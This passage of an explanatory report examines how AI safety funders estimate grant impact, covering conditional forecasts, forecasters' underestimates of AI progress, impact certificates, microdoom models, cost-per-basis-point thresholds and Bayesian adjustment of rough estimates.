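| By 2070, investment in AI is high but indicators of safety are low | 0.54% | 10.19% |
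| By 2070, there is no artificial general intelligence that passes tests of alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Across all resolution years, the best popular question scored 0.28%. This suggests that most questions on public forecasting sites are poorly suited to this purpose.

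The rankings are not very reliable, because only four to six experts rated each question and one expert's strong opinion could push a question to the top. Forecasters also found the task hard. Some first gave answers implying that extinction together with an earlier event was more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts.

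They also didn't require the earlier events to cause extinction, so a funder would be wrong to assume that preventing one of those events reduces risk. If a grant made it easier for companies to hide power-seeking AI systems, fewer incidents would be discovered and forecasters might worry less, but the danger would be greater.

### Forecasters' record on AI

These methods depend on accurate forecasts, and forecasters have done badly on recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

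| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
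| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The errors went in both directions. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 looks too high, and progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

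The superforecasters in the conditional trees study put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. Superforecasters' track record comes mostly from other subjects, so their underestimates of AI progress make it a weaker reason to trust them over experts. Underestimating progress doesn't prove that 0.25% is too low, because someone can expect powerful AI and still think it will be safe.

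Surprises in AI progress matter most when they change the forecasts with and without the grant by different amounts. Suppose an investigator gives a safety bill a 40% chance of passing with a grant and 20% without. Then AI advances much faster than expected, a serious incident frightens legislators, and the chances become 90% and 88%. The grant's effect has fallen from 20 percentage points to 2. But the bill is now far more likely to pass, and the funder will be tempted to count its passage as a success. The investigator could allow for this by making both forecasts twice, once for expected progress and once for much faster progress.

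### Paying for results afterward

Because forecasting is hard, some funders have tried judging projects after they are finished. With an impact certificate, investors pay for a project in exchange for a share of the credit, and a funder later buys the credit for what it thinks the results are worth. The investors do the forecasting and lose money if they are wrong. In an example from Manifund, an investor pays $3,000 for half of a forecasting project. A foundation later values the whole project at $18,000 and buys the investor's half for $9,000. The investor can only donate the profit to charity.

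The blogger Scott Alexander tested the idea with Manifold in 2023, using small projects related to forecasting. According to *Impact market mini grants results* (Alexander, 2023), investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, which the buyers valued at $21,125 to $31,125. Only three made a profit. The project that received the most money, $8,000, was one the buyers hadn't much wanted. A news site went ahead without any investment, and the buyers valued it at $6,000. Alexander rated the trial four out of ten.

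Even after waiting for the results, the judges disagreed about what they were worth. One judge valued a project in India at $50,000, but the median of the five judges' valuations was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so these valuations were still partly forecasts.

The most profitable project, a series of university workshops, shows that a project's counterfactual impact can remain unknown even after it ends. Its founder expected about 10 students and got 60. The judges knew the attendance but still had to guess what those students would have done otherwise. Alexander guessed that nine might eventually become committed effective altruists or rationalists, that about half of those would have found the community anyway, and that the project might therefore be worth $100,000, compared with its price of $7,500.

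In *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund concludes that its small-scale tests didn't succeed because the sums were too small to justify the added complexity. It still considers impact markets the best way to coordinate philanthropy at scale and plans demonstrations with fake dollars. A commenter objected that most of the work these markets pay for would have happened anyway.

A certificate also can't be worth less than zero, so investors lose the same amount whether an AI safety project achieves nothing or speeds up dangerous AI. They may therefore back projects that a careful funder would avoid.

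A buyer could deal with the commenter's objection by announcing in advance how it will estimate the counterfactual. For a fellowship, instead of paying for every graduate who gets a job, it could compare fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected and offer $20,000 for each additional person in safety work. If 65 of 100 fellows and 50 of 100 near misses were in safety jobs 18 months later, it would pay for 15 people, or $300,000. Investors would then have a reason to find programs that change what people do, and to make sure someone follows up with the near misses.

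## Estimates of extinction risk averted per person and per dollar

Some people have tried to calculate what an additional person in safety work is worth by estimating how much each person or dollar lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. A funder that offers $20,000 for each additional person has instead guessed that value. The estimates are usually in basis points (0.01 percentage points) or microdooms (one in a million). One basis point is 100 microdooms.

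### Microdooms per person

Three simple models from 2023 estimate how many microdooms one AI safety professional averts. All of them start from a field of 350 people.

| Model | What it assumes | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A field of 100,000 people would lower risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns | 49 for the next person |
| Linear | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower risk by 10 points | 10 for each new person |
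| Pareto | The existing 350 people lower risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of this | Mean 286, median 31 |

In the logarithmic model, every doubling of the workforce lowers risk by the same amount. With n people,

risk reduction = 0.20 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)

The next person adds roughly the slope of this curve, which at 350 people is

0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.5) ≈ 0.00005

That is about 50 microdooms, close to the published 49. The result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and 500 in other safety work. With the combined total of 1,100, the same formula gives 16 microdooms.

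The Pareto model describes people who already work in the field, not the next person to join. Its mean is higher than its 90th percentile (269 microdooms) because a few people account for nearly all of the effect. A curve that fits the published percentiles attributes about a third of the field's total effect to one person. If a program's 20 graduates resembled the existing field, they would avert 5,700 microdooms in expectation. Twenty people at the median would avert only 620, so nearly all of the program's value would depend on whether it had found someone exceptional.

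None of the three models allows for displacement. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 calculation by a student choosing a career, counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as a net addition. Applying that percentage would cut 16 microdooms to about 5. The student found no measurements to support the 30%.

### Assuming the total, then dividing it

The Pareto mean of 286 is just the assumed 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The other two models are less obvious versions of the same calculation, since each derives one person's share from an assumed reduction in risk by a whole workforce. This method is circular if the aim is to find out whether safety work reduces risk. It also gives two organizations with 20 staff each the same credit, even if one achieves nothing.

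There is at least a good argument for the curve's logarithmic shape. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that when a problem's difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. The value of a little extra work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will do before they need the solution. Today's headcount is therefore the wrong denominator if the field will grow a lot before dangerous AI arrives.

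An online calculator uses Cotton-Barratt's approach to estimate one researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe. It asks for the risk from AI after everyone else's safety work, the share of bad outcomes that a doubling of the research community would prevent, and the size of that community when dangerous AI arrives. With a logarithmic curve,

chance = risk × share prevented by doubling ÷ (size × ln 2)

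If the risk of extinction from AI is 10% and doubling the size of the AI safety community would reduce that risk by a tenth, one more researcher averts about 3 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of extinction) in a community that will have 5,000 people, or about 13 in one that will have 1,100.

Doubling research effort is easier to picture than an ideal workforce of 100,000, but its effect on risk is still a guess. The student assumes that each doubling cuts risk by 5%, a figure based on a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10%, and says that nobody has measured this. The same range appears in the discussion of an earlier model, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, also without measurements to support it.

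Inputs can be badly wrong even when someone could look them up. The student had used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%, 33 times as high. The student couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from, but thought an AI model used to find sources was probably involved.

The economist Li Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead calculates how productive the research would have to be for a given plan to work. In one scenario, a company must cut the danger from its final model 57-fold to stay under a monthly limit on risk. If research is as productive as one group of forecasters' judgments imply, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all of the company's computing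 power devoted to safety. The company has 30 months, so the plan can work only if research is at least 0.57 times as productive as those judgments imply. Gan doesn't estimate the actual productivity, but others can debate whether it meets this threshold.

An organization can also start from its own work instead of the field's total. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* compares when advanced AI might arrive with when researchers might learn to align it, then asks what part an organization plays in alignment and how much one person helps the organization. As an invented example, say that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years, and that unaligned AI would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time. An organization that gets alignment solved one month sooner, within those ten years, makes the difference if AI arrives in exactly that month:

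1/120 × 0.30 = 0.25%, or 25 basis points

Someone responsible for 1% of that speedup averts 25 microdooms. The one-month figure is also a guess, but the organization can look for evidence, such as how far behind other teams were.

### How large is the risk to begin with?

The logarithmic model's main assumption, that a workforce lowers risk by 20 percentage points, can hold only if the risk is at least 20%. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. At least a quarter of them said 14% or less, which would make the model's assumption impossible.

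The organizers' question covers every cause, not only AI, and respondents understood disempowerment differently. One put the risk of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Critics also complained that the summit had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle. Disagreement is even wider outside that circle, and the superforecasters in the conditional trees study put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25%.

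If a program removes 1% of extinction risk, it averts 5 basis points using the lowest risk estimate at the summit and 95 using the highest. Using the superforecasters' estimate, it averts a quarter of a basis point.

People also have to agree on the period an estimate covers. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that many calculations wrongly focus on cumulative risk, meaning the risk over humanity's whole future, instead of the risk in a particular period. Consider a grant that lowers this decade's risk by one basis point. If there is no risk afterward, it also adds one basis point to humanity's chance of long-run survival. If each of the next ten centuries carries a 20% risk, only 11% of the futures the grant saves get through all ten, so it adds about a tenth of a basis point. Two funders who agree about the grant's effect this decade could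 therefore report totals that differ tenfold, which is why an estimate should always give an end date.

### What should a basis point cost?

In work for SoGive some years ago, Sempere graded ten ways to evaluate projects and proposed three thresholds for the cost of reducing existential risk.

| Threshold | Price per basis point | How a funder would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear buy | About $5.4 million | Fund anything this cheap enthusiastically |
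| Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Prefer projects that beat it |
| Ceiling | About $3 billion | Reject anything more expensive |

For the clear buy, Sempere assumed that donors concerned about existential risk had $3 billion to $15 billion, and that the total risk was 7–30%. They should be happy to spend all of their money to eliminate all of the risk. For example, spending $9 billion to remove 18 percentage points would cost $5 million per basis point. This threshold rises with the money available, and would be about four times as high if a quarter of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders say they will give away also went to reducing existential risk.

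The ceiling is based on the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, in which 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and bring the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges gives a total of about $32 trillion for 10,000 basis points, or $3.2 billion per basis point. Sempere admits that this isn't a strict limit on what a small donor should pay, but treats a higher price as a warning of gross inefficiency.

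Sempere estimated the price of averting risk through technical research by dividing what the safety community had cost by the risk it had averted. The highest price is about 700 times the lowest. The last column of the table gives each input's approximate share of this uncertainty, measured as the variance of the logarithm of the price.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
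| Risk the community has averted | 0.01% | 2% | 200 | 67% |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 33 | 30% |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 2% |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 | 1% |

Combining all the most favorable inputs gives $315,000 per basis point, and combining all the least favorable gives $10.5 billion, a 33,000-fold range. If the inputs are independent, they would rarely all fall at the same extreme. Allowing for this narrows the range to roughly 640-fold, close to Sempere's. Better accounting would barely help, because the range would still be 200-fold if evaluators knew everything except how much risk the community had averted.

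SoGive disagreed with all four of Sempere's inputs. It suspected that the community had averted more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, all of which would make research more cost-effective. It also thought each person might cost more, which would have the opposite effect. Sempere counted only the community's positive effects, although the community may also have increased risk.

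The estimate depends heavily on the choice of average. The median price is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because in a few simulations the community spent a great deal and averted almost no risk. Averaging the basis points averted per $1 million instead gives 0.136, equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget should use this last average because it gives the expected reduction in risk, whereas the $94 billion mean would wrongly make the research look hopeless.

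Earlier thresholds were mostly much higher. When someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much people would pay to avert one basis point, answers included $100 million to $1 billion, $3.5 billion, and upwards of $70 billion (Sempere's own at the time). Some of these answers estimate the value of averting a basis point rather than the cost. Averting one basis point would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, and saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $4 billion. That figure is relevant to choosing between AI safety and global health, but a donor choosing between AI safety projects should look for the lowest cost per basis point. Sempere compares this to buying headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner but cost less than $500.

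For example, a fellowship might cost $3 million and add 15 people to the field. At 16 microdooms each, they would avert 2.4 basis points of extinction risk, at $1.25 million per basis point. If donors also pay the 15 people $110,000 a year for five years, the price rises to $4.7 million per basis point, still just under the clear-buy threshold. But if the ideal workforce would lower risk by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the price is $47 million. The fellowship can measure how many people it added, but it can't determine from its records which of the last two prices is right.

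A funder can also work backward from the clear-buy threshold, as Gan does. To meet it, a $10 million grant has to avert about 1.9 basis points of risk. If nobody can describe a plausible way for the grant to do so, the funder has reason to doubt that it meets the threshold, even without an estimate of its effect.

### Pulling rough estimates toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should adjust estimates like these before acting on them. A donor already has some idea of how much good donations usually do, which is called a prior. A rough estimate should move the donor only a little way from the prior, and a precise one much further. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

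adjusted value = (prior ÷ P + estimate ÷ E) ÷ (1 ÷ P + 1 ÷ E)

where P is the variance of the prior and E is the variance of the estimate's error. Karnofsky uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the standard deviation is 3, the value falls to 1, and if it is 10, to about 0.1.

If the error is as large as the estimate itself, an estimate of X adjusts to X ÷ (X² + 1), so once X is above 1, a larger estimate gives a smaller adjusted value. Karnofsky thinks the discounts many people use instead look cautious but are often far too small. These people reason that even if an estimate is 99% likely to be worthless, 1% of a huge number is still huge.

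The formula also works on logarithms, which suit costs that vary by factors of ten. For example, a funder might expect AI safety grants to cost around $100 million per basis point, give or take a factor of ten, while an applicant estimates its own cost at $1 million. If the applicant's estimate is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the funder should estimate $10 million, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If it is uncertain by a factor of 100, the funder should estimate about $40 million. The applicant then still looks better than average, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 100.

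The adjustment depends on the prior, which people can dispute as much as the estimate. David Barry, a commenter, started from an estimate that charities treating a parasitic disease save a life for about $100, and assumed that this estimate applied to the top 5% of them. If the middle 95% of these charities span a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only a tenfold range, the figure is $260.

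The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior, but objected to assuming a normal or lognormal distribution in extreme cases. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, the formula will discount them too heavily. This objection has some force for AI safety, where the Pareto model attributes 90% of the impact to a tenth of the people. But nobody has measured how many basis points a typical grant averts, so a funder can't check the shape of the prior or its average.

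### The case for writing the numbers down

Karnofsky would rather state an intuition openly than rely on a formula that leaves out most of what the evaluator knows. But he conceded that outsiders can check a formula for fairness and consistency.

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, estimated how much extinction risk was averted by GovAI, a research group on AI governance then at Oxford. Sempere assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. Sempere also assumed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, mainly because its founder had taken a senior job at DeepMind. Sempere calculated that GovAI averted 8.1 basis points of extinction risk. Replacing the single numbers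 with ranges raised the estimate to 52 basis points.

Both results appear to be wrong. The first set of inputs gives

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points

The 8.1 is exactly half of this because Sempere also multiplied by the initial 50%. The ranges, treated as the lognormal distributions Sempere describes, average about 6 basis points, not 52, so using them should have lowered the estimate by almost two-thirds instead of raising it sixfold. Readers can find such errors in a written calculation, but not in a grantmaker's intuition. They can also see that the key input is the 5-point improvement, which Sempere thought could range from under 0.5 points to more than 5.

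Explicit models can also help people settle disagreements. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long dispute in California among oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies over old offshore oil platforms. A model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations then agreed on a plan. But the parties could check many of the facts about platforms, such as what removing one costs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of extinction risk at all. Funders have to choose between grants anyway, and for them the better use of such estimates is to find out which assumption a disagreement depends on.

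### Comparing projects with each other

Evaluators can avoid estimating absolute risk by asking judges how valuable one project is compared with another. If a judge says grant A is worth three times as much as grant B, that answer can stay the same even if the judge's estimate of extinction risk doubles. This method works only if judges give reasonably consistent answers.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers compared 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Using an app that showed them two works at a time, they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Their rankings were fairly similar, though one researcher rated his own forum question higher than the others did.

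The researchers agreed much less about how much the works differed in value. The ratio between the most and least valuable work was about 100,000 for one researcher and about 4 trillion for another. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, which was 100 times as valuable as a third, which was twice as valuable as a fourth. This implies that the first was 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when comparing the two directly, the same person said 33. The ratios matter more to a funder than the order, because it has to decide whether one project is worth ten times the budget of another.

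Sempere then asked six people to judge Open Philanthropy's large AI safety grants from 2018. Each person used both the app and a tree of comparisons, in which they compared grants within a category and then compared the categories. A person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group's final estimates mostly agreed. Sempere considers this weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, since people may have deferred to one another. Recording each person's estimates before the discussion, as Sempere did, at least shows how much of the agreement came from talking.

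The exercise took about three to five hours of people's time per grant. Sempere calculated that covering every grant in effective altruism would take the equivalent of between 0.5 and 2 full-time staff, which seems small for a field that spends hundreds of millions of dollars. But he would use quick comparisons only for minor decisions, and explicit models of each project's path to impact for important ones.

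*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a larger survey, of 50 people with experience in AI alignment. They compared achievements with one extra technical researcher graduating from a program like MATS, which the median respondent valued at $125,000. The medians have some strange implications: a typical AI journalist is worth 1.2 such researchers, one extraordinary researcher is worth more than a new organization, and improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points is worth only about $8.1 million to a good grantmaker. One reader thought the policy figure absurdly low because the US government can make binding rules for the leading AI companies, while others replied that the question was too vague to answer.

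However, people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and the same was true of outreach and of technical research. The survey therefore seems to have measured real opinions, though those opinions may be wrong.

Relative values also can't show whether any of the projects is worth funding, because a judge can rank grants even if none of them is useful. Converting relative values into basis points requires at least one absolute estimate. In the grants experiment, one participant guessed that a year of Paul Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%, or 3 basis points. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the resulting estimate for every grant the participant compared with it is ten times too high, even if the comparisons were perfect.
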